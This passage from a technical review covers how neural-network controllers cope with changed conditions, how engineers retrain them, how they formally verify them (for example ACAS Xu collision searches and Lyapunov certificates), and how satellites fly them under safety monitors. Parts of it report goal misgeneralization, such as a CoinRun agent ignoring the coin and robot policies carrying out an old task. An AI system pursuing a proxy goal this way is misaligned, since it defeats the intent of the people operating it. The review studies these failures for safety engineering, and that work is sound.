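| Objects added or moved | Surroundings | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Instruction reworded | Wording, not the goal | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Arm starts in another pose | Starting state only | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

The last row is the most revealing because the robot, cameras, room and task stay the same, and only the starting angles of the arm's joints change. If π0 had learned to reach competently for a remembered place, it should still succeed, because the object has not moved. Its fall from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent suggests that it had memorised movements that work only from the usual starting position. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a loss of capability, which an auditor can find by watching a few runs.

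The "objects" row looks mild compared with the collapse in LIBERO-PRO, partly because it includes runs where the researchers only added clutter. Several policies performed fairly well with the clutter but much worse when the researchers moved the target. Fei and colleagues describe the changes in general as modest, but some tests doubled the camera's distance from the scene or moved it far around the side. Few engineers would expect any controller to cope with that without recalibration.

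To test a real change of goal, the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the old task. On one of the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. It therefore tolerated reworded instructions largely because it didn't use them. Supplying the goal as an input doesn't help if the network could perform perfectly in training without using it.

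Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, added changes to the plant. They tested seven policies, each in 200 normal runs and 13,200 altered ones, covering 22 changes at three strengths. Overall success fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. With a delay of five control steps between command and movement, every policy kept only between 15.7 and 44.5 per cent of its normal success. When the mass and friction of objects changed by up to a factor of two, the policies kept about 70 per cent on average. Among the sensor changes, they kept 33 per cent when part of the image was covered and 39 per cent when readings of the hand's position were false. They kept 78 per cent when extra objects were added to the surroundings.

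These overall drops may exaggerate the effect of the changes. A policy called TBD-VLA kept only about 68 per cent of its normal success under mild motion blur, but stronger blur reduced it almost no further. Similarly, five policies kept roughly 60 to 73 per cent whether the researchers added one distracting clause to the instruction or three. Some other difference between the normal and altered runs could account for part of the loss seen with even the mildest changes. Comparisons between changes are therefore more reliable than the overall drops, as are steep declines as a change gets stronger, such as the one for delay.

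### What does carry over

Newer policies do better. In Zhou and colleagues' test with moved objects, π0.5 completed 38 per cent of one group of tasks, while OpenVLA and π0 completed none. It also had the highest scores in LIBERO-MOR, both in normal runs (97 per cent) and in altered ones (63 per cent). Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That is better evidence of transfer to new surroundings than any test in a simulated kitchen, though it comes from the company that built the model.

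Changing how a policy represents movement can also help. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to a local frame that depends on what the robot observes, rather than in fixed coordinates for the whole room. A movement such as "forward and slightly down" can then keep the same description when the arm starts elsewhere. On LIBERO-Plus, the policy completed 69.7 per cent of tasks with a moved camera and 66.0 per cent with a new starting pose. The highest scores among the ten earlier policies on the full benchmark were 65.1 and 46.2 per cent respectively, from two different policies.

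Some of the clearest evidence for reuse comes from *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a network to move a physically simulated rat so that it copied recordings of real ones. The network's encoder compresses the next few moments of the target movement into a short list of numbers, which the researchers call a motor intention. Its decoder combines that list with readings from the body to command the rat's 38 actuators.

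The researchers then froze the decoder's weights and trained a new network to supply the motor intentions for two new tasks: walking at a set speed on flat ground and climbing out of a bowl with uneven sides. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same tasks from scratch, with five random starts for each approach. The networks with the reused decoder learned both tasks, while those trained from scratch learned to walk but never got the rat out of the bowl.

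Training from scratch also solved the bowl once the researchers replaced the torque actuators with ones that hold a commanded position, which makes control easier. Reusing the decoder limited the rat's walking speed to about 0.6 metres per second, roughly two standard deviations above the average in the recordings, while networks trained from scratch reached up to 2.0. When the researchers added more noise to the body readings while training the decoder, the rat later reached higher speeds, but with a less natural gait.

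Changing the mass of the rat's head, either during training or afterwards, also left the decoder's tracking error close to normal over the range tested. A new body is a much larger change, and Zhang and colleagues train a new controller for it.

Freezing part of a controller helps an auditor because anything already established about the unchanged weights still holds. But the new upper network may send the frozen part motor intentions that the old encoder never produced, so tests of the old closed loop don't cover the new one.

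### Training on many versions of the plant

Engineers who expect changes can prepare for them with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator from run to run, for example by making the load heavier, the motor weaker or the sensor noisier. They hope the real machine will fall within the range of simulated ones.

A network without memory must use one rule for the whole range. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* that this can make the network overly cautious. Using one rule can even make the task impossible. In the scalar plant discussed earlier, no amount of training can find a fixed gain that works for two actuators if one is more than 11 times as strong as the other.

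Memory removes that limit. Suppose the controller remembers its last command u and the error x before it. Once it reads the new error x', it can calculate the actuator's strength as

b = (x' − 1.2x)/u

and use a gain of 1/b from then on. A network that receives several recent readings can learn to do something similar without anyone writing the formula. Its weights stay fixed, but its response changes with what it has just observed. The price is longer and harder training, because the network has to learn good behaviour for plants that respond very differently.

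Randomisation helps only with what the engineers vary. The CoinRun levels differed in layout, obstacles and difficulty, but the coin never moved, and the network learned to ignore it. Once someone has noticed such a gap, a small amount of the right variation can help considerably. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level.

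### Adapting while the machine runs

Another approach is to adjust the controller's parameters during operation. Classical adaptive control does this with a fixed update rule that compares the plant's actual response with the desired one and corrects the difference. Raguse and colleagues observe that its guarantees usually assume constant or slowly changing conditions, which is a poor fit for an aircraft whose dynamics change quickly. Newer methods estimate a local model of the aircraft in flight and use it to keep improving the control law. Konatala and colleagues flight-tested such a law in 2024, but how well it adapts depends on how good the estimated model is.

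Raguse and colleagues combined the two traditions for a small fixed-wing aircraft. A conventional controller, designed from a model of the aircraft, does the basic work. A network trained by reinforcement learning then corrects for differences between the model and the real aircraft. For roll, the correction has the form

correction = −(c0 + c1·aileron + c2·elevator + c3·rudder)

where c0 estimates an unexpected constant disturbance and the other three numbers estimate how far each control surface's effect differs from the model. Pitch and yaw have similar formulas, which makes 12 estimates in total. The network never moves the control surfaces directly. It reads the current observation and the three before it, and decides how fast each estimate should rise or fall, within set limits.

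This design is easier to audit than a network that issues every command. The estimates have a physical meaning, so an engineer could log them and notice, for example, that the elevator seems to have lost a fifth of its effect. The limits also restrict how far the network can move the controller from its conventional design. But nobody can read the rule the network uses to update the estimates.

After 130 million training steps, the researchers tested the design on one simulated flight with changes in direction, altitude and speed. The conventional controller alone tracked pitch poorly and exceeded the 30-degree limit on roll. The adaptive version tracked the commands accurately and stayed within its limits. But only the adaptive version had a safety filter, which overrides commands near a limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the network.

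In a further test, the aircraft no longer moved as the adaptive part predicted when the safety filter overrode a command. In a version without special precautions, the network adapted as if the aircraft itself had changed, and its estimates climbed to their limits. Raguse and colleagues prevented this problem, which a designer could easily miss, by signaling to the adaptive part which deviations came from the filter. Components that are each sensible alone can interfere with each other, so an audit has to cover them together.

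The method also assumes that every change acts where the control surfaces act, and that its size and rate of change have known bounds. It can therefore compensate for a weaker elevator, but it wasn't designed for a failed sensor, an elevator that no longer moves, or a new mission.

### What retraining can cost

When adaptation isn't enough, engineers can fine-tune the existing weights on new data. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Average success across the altered tasks rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent, but the gains were uneven. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, while success from a new starting pose, the weakest result, rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The scores cover only the altered tasks, so they don't measure whether the policy got worse at the original ones.

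Retraining can make a network lose old skills, a well-known risk called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights produce the commands for every state, so an adjustment that improves the commands for states in the new data also changes the commands for other states. If the new data contain no examples from the old conditions, training does not correct those changes. Sometimes the old and new tasks also need different control laws. For instance, retuning the scalar plant's gain for an actuator ten times as strong would leave the loop unstable if someone reinstalled the old actuator.

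Reinforcement learning makes forgetting worse, because the network's own behaviour determines which states it trains on. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied networks that already played the later parts of a game well. Fine-tuning began with the early parts, and by the time the networks reached the later parts, they had become worse at them. Standard methods for preserving old behaviour largely fixed this, and in NetHack they helped raise the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. A controller fine-tuned on normal operation could lose its emergency responses in the same way, and routine tests wouldn't reveal the loss.

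Repeated retraining can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks. In an earlier version of the study, networks learned to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot while repeatedly changing the friction under its feet, and standard reinforcement learning performed increasingly badly.

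The decline happens partly because some ReLU units end up outputting zero for every input. Training can't adjust the incoming weights of such a unit, because small changes to them have no effect on the output. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random weights. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) compared a wider range of remedies, partly on games from the same family as CoinRun. Methods that renew the network worked consistently, but several others failed, and some were worse than doing nothing.

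For most controllers, a reduced ability to learn is a smaller worry than forgetting. A firm that retrains once a year can restore the full ability to learn by starting again from random weights, if it has kept the data and can afford the computing. The problem is more serious for a controller that keeps learning in service for years. Both approaches change the weights, which raises the question of whether the controller must be approved again.

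### Whether anyone can tell in advance

Adaptation is most likely to work when engineers know what form a change will take, even if they don't know its size. A few numbers can describe a weaker motor, a heavier load or a steady wind, and a controller can estimate those numbers while it runs. It has to estimate them faster than they change, and the motors must still be strong enough to correct for the change. If the right command becomes a different function of the sensor readings, as with a new goal or a new type of sensor, someone usually has to retrain at least part of the network. The rat example shows that engineers may be able to leave the part that moves the body unchanged.

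It is much harder to predict whether a particular network will still work after a particular change, and its score on normal tasks is a poor guide. In LIBERO-MOR, the policies AVA-VLA and CogACT completed 95 and 94 per cent of normal tasks, but 50 and 58 per cent of altered ones. Testing each change separately isn't enough either. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair of changes, and found that pairs did more harm than the separate results would predict.

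The training data are a better guide, but an unreliable one. Engineers could have estimated the rat's top speed from the recordings before reusing the decoder, and a policy that had always started from nearly the same pose was likely to struggle from another. But Langosco and colleagues found that varying the reward's position during training worked very differently in two games. In CoinRun, a little variety in the coin's position was enough, while in a maze where the reward was cheese, the network still relied on the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. An engineer could not have predicted how much variety each game needed from what was known about the games beforehand.

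## Formal proofs about controllers that nobody can read

Engineers often can't predict how a network will behave, but a program can sometimes prove that the network will meet a requirement in every state within a stated range. Nobody has to understand the weights, because the program only needs limits on the numbers they can produce, which it can calculate layer by layer.

### Bounding a command

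Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose that x can be anything from 0 to 2, and that the command u must stay between −3 and 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, so −2·ReLU(x) lies between −4 and 0. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so 2·ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two ranges gives −4 to 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement. The command falls from 0 to −2 as x rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at −2, so its true range is −2 to 0. A command of −4 would need x to be 2 in one unit and at most 1 in the other. The calculated range includes −4 because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same x.

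Splitting the range at x = 1 helps. Below 1, the second unit is off and the bounds are exactly −2 to 0. Above 1, the two terms range from −4 to −2 and from 0 to 2, which gives −4 to 0. These bounds prove the upper limit of 1 but not the lower limit of −3. The program can finish the proof by adding the formulas instead of the ranges, because above 1 both units are on and −2x + 2(x − 1) is always −2.

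A large network has too many switching points for a program to split at all of them, so modern verifiers keep linear formulas even for units that may switch. Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial how the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN does this. If a unit's input y can range from −1 to 1, its output is at most (y + 1)/2 and at least αy, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, y is x − 1, so the upper line is x/2 and u ≤ −2x + x = −x, which is never above 0. For the lower limit, a slope of α = 1 gives exactly −2, while α = 0 gives −4. The program therefore finds the exact range without splitting, but only if it picks a good slope.

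When the bounds are still too wide, the verifier uses branch and bound. It cuts the box of possible inputs in two, computes new bounds for each half, discards the halves where the bounds prove the requirement, and cuts the others again. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds because fewer units can switch inside them. Graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues usually begin with a quick search for an input that breaks the requirement, since one such input is enough to show that the controller fails it. If the verifier runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown", and the controller may still be safe.

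### Why some proofs take too long

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) builds on this result. Verification is hard because ReLU units can act as logic gates, which is also why the questions about explaining a decision are hard.

This is a worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. When the program splits the input range, the number of inputs often matters more than the number of weights. For example, cutting each of the HalfCheetah runner's 17 inputs into ten pieces would produce 10^17 boxes, although good bounds can make most of those cuts unnecessary.

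A verdict of "unsafe" also doesn't measure how unsafe the network is. In a toy network from Marzari and colleagues, 8,951 of 10,201 input settings (87.7 per cent) broke the requirement. A standard verifier would return the same verdict for a network with one bad setting. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the bad settings is #P-complete, and offered a faster method that gives a lower limit on their share with a chosen level of confidence. Even an exact share wouldn't give the probability of failure in service, because a plant spends far more time in some states than in others.

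### A correct proof about a loop that fails

The two-unit network now meets its requirement for every x from 0 to 2. Suppose an engineer connects it to the scalar plant from earlier, x' = 1.2x + u, to bring x to zero. From x = 1, the command is −2 and the next state is −0.8. Both units output zero for negative x, so the command is then zero and x moves further from zero, to −0.96, −1.15 and −1.38. The same happens from nearly every starting value between 0 and 2.

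The proof is still true, but it concerns an open-loop property, which is a requirement on a single input and output of the network. The plant left the proven range after one step. To show that the plant stays safe, a proof has to cover the closed loop.

### ACAS Xu

Researchers have tested this distinction most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It receives the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's own previous advice. It advises the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that there is no conflict.

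Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), the tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. An alternative design compresses them about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs, which makes 13,305 weights per network and about 600,000 in total.

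The networks became a standard test for verifiers, mostly on open-loop properties. One such property requires a network to command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that fails this check has an obvious fault, but passing it doesn't show that the turn comes early enough or that later advice won't undo it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop prevents collisions. They added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. Each network then gives the same advice everywhere in a grid cell, so the verification program can find that advice by running the network once. The program doesn't need to calculate bounds inside the network, and the method works for networks of any size or type.

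The search runs backwards from collisions:

1. The program divides all collision states into small sets. A collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.
2. For each set, it calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advice the ownship was following.
3. It runs the networks on the grid cells that cover those earlier states, and keeps only the cells where they would have given that advice.
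4. It repeats steps 2 and 3. If no states are left, nothing leads to that collision. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres), where the system starts to operate, it has found a complete path to a collision.

Bak and Tran favoured the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the ownship obeyed every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states to check. The program usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. They then replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

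They describe four of these encounters. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this but would probably require retraining the networks. In a more worrying case, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the ownship back into that path. In another collision, the ownship is flying at 964 feet per second.

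The fourth collision takes 159 seconds to develop, and the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although its direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the collision is partly due to how engineers chose to represent the angle, which an auditor could have noticed without reading any weights.

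Random testing could easily have missed the more extreme cases. In encounters where the vertical separation was shrinking, Bak and Tran found a collision in only about one of every 21 million random simulations. The fastest ownship in those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found. The usual safety measure for such systems compares the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without the system. It can also miss the turn-back case, because a system can prevent many collisions overall and still cause some that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

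Bak and Tran did prove safety for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using a finer grid. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. But these speeds, about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, are faster than airliners cruise. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found the system unsafe. The proof also covers only the version with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. An intruder closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

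These results concern an early prototype, not the table-based system that the aviation standards group developed. They also don't show that compression caused the collisions, because the original tables might have failed too if the ownship was too slow to escape once the intruder came within range.

Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could be useful in a finished product. A controller that always rounds its inputs behaves like a large table, so it is much easier to verify, but it usually controls slightly less well. An earlier study took 227 hours of processor time to prove that a similar system with smaller networks and fixed speeds was safe. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method verified the rounded version of the larger networks in 61 seconds, or about two hours of processor time across the whole server.

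### Following every path forwards

Most closed-loop methods use reachability analysis, which works forwards from a box of possible states. At each step, they compute a new box that contains every state the plant could reach next. If no box touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the steps computed, or forever if the boxes stop reaching new states.

Small overestimates can build up quickly. Suppose the scalar plant uses the law u = −x and its state x starts in [−1, 1]. The next state is 0.2x, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. But if the program treats the state and the command as separate ranges, it adds the range of 1.2x, [−1.2, 1.2], to the range of u, [−1, 1], and gets [−2.2, 2.2]. After five steps, the computed limit is about 51.5, while the true one is about 0.0003. As with the two-unit network, keeping the formulas instead of only their ranges avoids the problem.

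Clavière and colleagues designed a forward method that covers every instant, not just whole seconds. For ACAS Xu, however, they used a much simplified encounter in which both aircraft flew at the same height and at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and the ownship detected the intruder from 8,000 feet away.

Taylor methods approximate functions with curves instead of straight lines. In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) put a trained network into a spacecraft's equations of motion and approximated the resulting flight by a polynomial in the starting position. The approximation is accurate only near its centre, so the program splits the range of starting positions wherever the estimated error is too large. With a polynomial of order 4, halving the width of a region divides the error bound by 32. The method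 needs smooth networks, so Evans and Armellin used units based on the sine function instead of ReLU.

They assessed two controllers:

| | Rendezvous with another spacecraft | Flight from Earth to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 inputs, 5 layers of 32 units | 7 inputs, 5 layers of 64 units |
| Starting positions | 110 by 300 metres | 250,000 by 250,000 by 50,000 kilometres |
| Requirement | arrive within about 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second | reach Mars's sphere of influence at no more than about 326 metres per second relative to Mars |
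| Regions after splitting | 35 | 478 |
| Result | 92.2% of the starting area safe | a large part unsafe |

For the Mars flight, even a tiny error in certain directions from the planned start put the spacecraft in an unsafe region. Evans and Armellin say that engineers could judge this controller inadequate and might have to retrain and reassess it until it is acceptable. A map of safe and unsafe starts is more useful to a mission planner than a single pass-or-fail result.

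But their method is not quite a proof, because Evans and Armellin estimate the polynomial's omitted terms from how quickly the earlier ones shrink. This is reasonable but could be wrong, whereas a strict Taylor method would compute a guaranteed limit on those terms. They also varied only the starting position, not the starting speed.

### Certificates

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, point out that a simple approach to following the plant over many time steps needs a copy of the network for each step, so the problem quickly becomes too large. A certificate avoids this by reducing a claim about the whole future to a claim about one step.

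The law that levelled off at −1 and +1 in the scalar plant gives an easy example. Let V(x) be the absolute value of x. If V is at most 1, the next state is a fifth as large. If x is between 1 and 4, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is at most 0.95x, and negative states behave the same way. So from any start between −4 and 4, V shrinks by at least 5 per cent at every step, and the plant settles towards zero. A function that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the plant runs is called a Lyapunov function. A barrier function instead has high values in unsafe states, and the proof shows that the plant can never cross from low values to high ones.

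Engineers can't usually guess a suitable function for a complicated plant, so they train a second neural network to serve as V. Nobody can read that network either, but this doesn't matter as long as a verifier can check it. Mandal and colleagues combine both kinds of certificate for tasks where the plant must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. V has to meet three conditions, for some limits α and β with α larger than β:

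- V is at most β in every starting state.
- Wherever V is at most β and the plant hasn't reached the goal, V falls by at least a fixed amount ε in the next step.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.

If β is 10, ε is 0.1 and V is never negative, the plant must reach the goal within about 100 steps. It can't become unsafe on the way, because V would have to rise from 10 or less to α. The verifier only has to consider one step, but for every state in the range.

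Mandal and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The certificates had to show that the spacecraft reaches its destination and never breaks a speed limit that depends on its position. To make training easier, the team fixed V in advance for all goal states and unsafe states, so that the third condition holds automatically. For larger regions, they trained a series of certificates that together cover the task.

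Li and colleagues' verifier works on boxes, but the set of states with V below some limit ρ usually has a curved edge. They therefore use the verifier to prove that for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still inside the box. Without the last condition, the plant could enter unchecked states outside the box, as it does with the two-unit network.

States very close to the target are also hard to verify, because V hardly changes there and the bounds can't distinguish a tiny decrease from none. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues exclude a small area around the target and prove that the plant enters it and stays there. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) use a separate linear analysis near the target, like the one for the classical pendulum law.

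### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, blocking the command that led to the unsafe state is often too late. A car already driving too fast, for example, will hit the obstacle even if it brakes. Retraining can prevent the failure, but it changes the controller everywhere and so may introduce new failures. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore use the failed proof to decide what to change.

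The program ReachECO repairs controllers that divide the state space into cells and issue one command per cell. These controllers are trained as networks of small lookup tables, which can be converted exactly into digital circuits. ReachECO encloses the reachable states in boxes and follows them forwards until a box includes an unsafe state. It then tries other commands, and if none works, it goes back another step and tries there. Several repairs may need to change the same cell, so it searches for a combination of repairs that gives each cell a single command. Finally, it adds a small circuit that corrects the chosen cells, and checks the closed loop again from the earliest step that the repair affects.

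One test used a cruise control that must keep the car from hitting the one in front. In some states the car would crash even under full braking, and repair is easier if these states are identified in advance. The table compares methods on this task. Each time includes verification, except where there is no proof.

| Method | Knew the hopeless states? | Time | Commands changed | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
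| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the same kind of controller | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | Yes |
| Adding a patch to a ReLU network | Yes | 88 s | 1.2% | No |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | 19 s | 12.6% | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | No | 47 s | 41.4% | No |

The patched ReLU network changed least, partly because it was safer to begin with, but the verifier couldn't process its new structure. ReachECO's proofs cover unlimited time, and the repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Safety and performance didn't conflict here, perhaps because crashes reduce both.

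In another test, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs. If the runs were independent, that would support a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Nobody knows whether this fixed a real fault, because the violation may have been too rare to appear in the samples or may have come from the verifier's overestimates. An engineer may accept an unnecessary repair if it makes a proof possible and the controller still does its job.

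Kresse and colleagues also repaired controllers for a docking task from AINNCS, a verification competition for control systems with neural networks. In the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, they changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. All their tasks have fairly few state variables, and they call larger systems the most important challenge ahead.

### What a proof takes for granted

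A verifier can prove only requirements that someone has written down. The CoinRun player that ignored the moved coin would satisfy "reach the end of the level without hitting an obstacle", so proving that requirement would not have revealed the fault. Clavière and colleagues argue that engineers usually can't write a complete specification for a neural network, because they have only examples of correct behaviour. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system, where a requirement such as "never come within 500 feet" is short and clear.

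Closed-loop proofs are harder when the controller uses a camera, because the proof has to include the formula that turns the state and surroundings into a sensor reading. For a speed sensor, this formula may be the true speed plus a small error, but for a camera it would have to describe every image the surroundings could produce, including those with rain or glare.

The proof also depends on the equations for the plant. Hu and colleagues estimate these equations from recorded data, so they don't need to know every constant in advance. But they assume that engineers can list every kind of term that might appear, such as the sine of an angle. If friction is missing from the list, the proof applies to a plant without friction. Xu and Tran's weaker pendulum controller was trained on a model without friction and failed on the real apparatus. A stability proof based on that model could have succeeded,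 but it would not have ruled out this failure.

Engineers can allow for some error in the model of the plant. In the scalar plant with the levelling law, the certificate for starts up to 4 assumed an actuator of strength b = 1. If the actuator loses 30 per cent of its strength, an error of 4 grows to 4.1 and then 4.22. If the verifier treats b as another input instead of fixing it at 1, and checks every value from 0.9 to 1.1, it can prove that V still shrinks by at least 2.5 per cent per step. Li and colleagues give similar conditions for bounded disturbances in general. Each uncertain quantity adds a dimension to the search, so a proof that makes fewer assumptions about the plant takes longer.

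Mathematics and computer arithmetic also limit these proofs. Hu and colleagues note that if the plant or network contains functions such as sine or tanh, no general method can decide stability over an unlimited range of states, so the proof must stay within a bounded region. Bak and Tran warn that rounding errors can make some verifiers' proofs unsound. Their own method simply runs the network, so it avoids this problem there.

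How much of a proof survives a change depends on what changes:

| Change | Proof about single commands | Proof about the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Repeat | Repeat |
| Different plant | Still holds | Repeat, unless the proof already covered the new plant |
| Different sensor, same network inputs | Still holds | Repeat, unless the proof allowed for the new errors |
| Wider range of starting states | Repeat for any new inputs | Repeat for the new starts |

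Retraining is the most disruptive of these because the bounds depend on every weight, so even a small adjustment can invalidate them. But repeating the proof takes mostly computing time, while replacing an explanation of the old weights may take researchers months. The requirement and the plant model stay the same, and the old certificate may still work. For example, V(x) = |x| also proves that the scalar plant is stable with a retrained law u = −0.8x, since the next state is then 0.4x. If the old certificate fails, the new controller may still be safe, but someone has to find another certificate to prove it.

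A controller that keeps learning in service never has a final set of weights to verify. Its makers would have to stop it and repeat the proof after every update, or prove safety for every set of weights the learning rule could produce. The second option is more realistic for a design like Raguse and colleagues' aircraft controller, whose network can adjust only 12 estimates within fixed limits, than for one that can change thousands of weights.

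## Controllers in service and the guards placed around them

A proof covers a model of the plant, so engineers also want to know how neural controllers behave on real machines. Most published tests are short, with the network typically in control for minutes at a time and a person or a simpler program ready to take over.

### Two satellites

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe a network that commanded the torque of all three wheels once per second. It trained entirely in simulation and reads 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the turning rates and the wheel speeds. In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the network brought the satellite within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds. The University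 of Würzburg, which developed the controller, calls this a world first.

A monitoring program, the Safety Cage, ran alongside the controller. It compared the satellite's data with fixed limits, such as a turning rate of 20 degrees per second, and would switch the controller off if the satellite exceeded a limit. The satellite would then drift without commands. This is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and collects enough power even while tumbling. Operators also limited experiments to 15 minutes.

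The wheels had faults that the simulator had left out. A wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. At low speeds, the wheels sometimes didn't react to commands, and the measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In one manoeuvre, a wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. The network kept overall control and reached the target once the wheel worked again.

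On 17 December the network completed seven manoeuvres in a row, settling in 44 to 96 seconds. It then held the satellite within 1 degree for 24 to 76 seconds, until the next manoeuvre or the end of the run. In a simulation of the same sequence, it held the satellite within 1 degree for 82 to 104 seconds. The network therefore transferred to the real satellite, but it settled more slowly than in simulation.

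These figures depend on the satellite's own gyroscope. A slow drift in its readings would make the satellite point in the wrong direction without increasing the recorded error. The test also doesn't show that networks control satellites better than conventional methods do. InnoCube's usual controller flew the same seven manoeuvres, but engineers had tuned it by hand for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees.

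Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, gave a network less authority on another small satellite. The network chose where the satellite should point, while conventional software drove the wheels. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. When the Sun came too close to the target direction, the network correctly gave up the target and turned the sensor away.

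Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor, and eight more with a copy of the satellite's control board added. The processor tests exposed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated and showed that the commands came too often for the satellite to settle between them.

### Aircraft, fusion plasma and cars

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a network added corrections to a conventional controller and kept learning in flight. Engineers simulated damage by locking one of the tail surfaces in place. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the pitch response, but that pilots experienced a tendency towards rolling oscillations.

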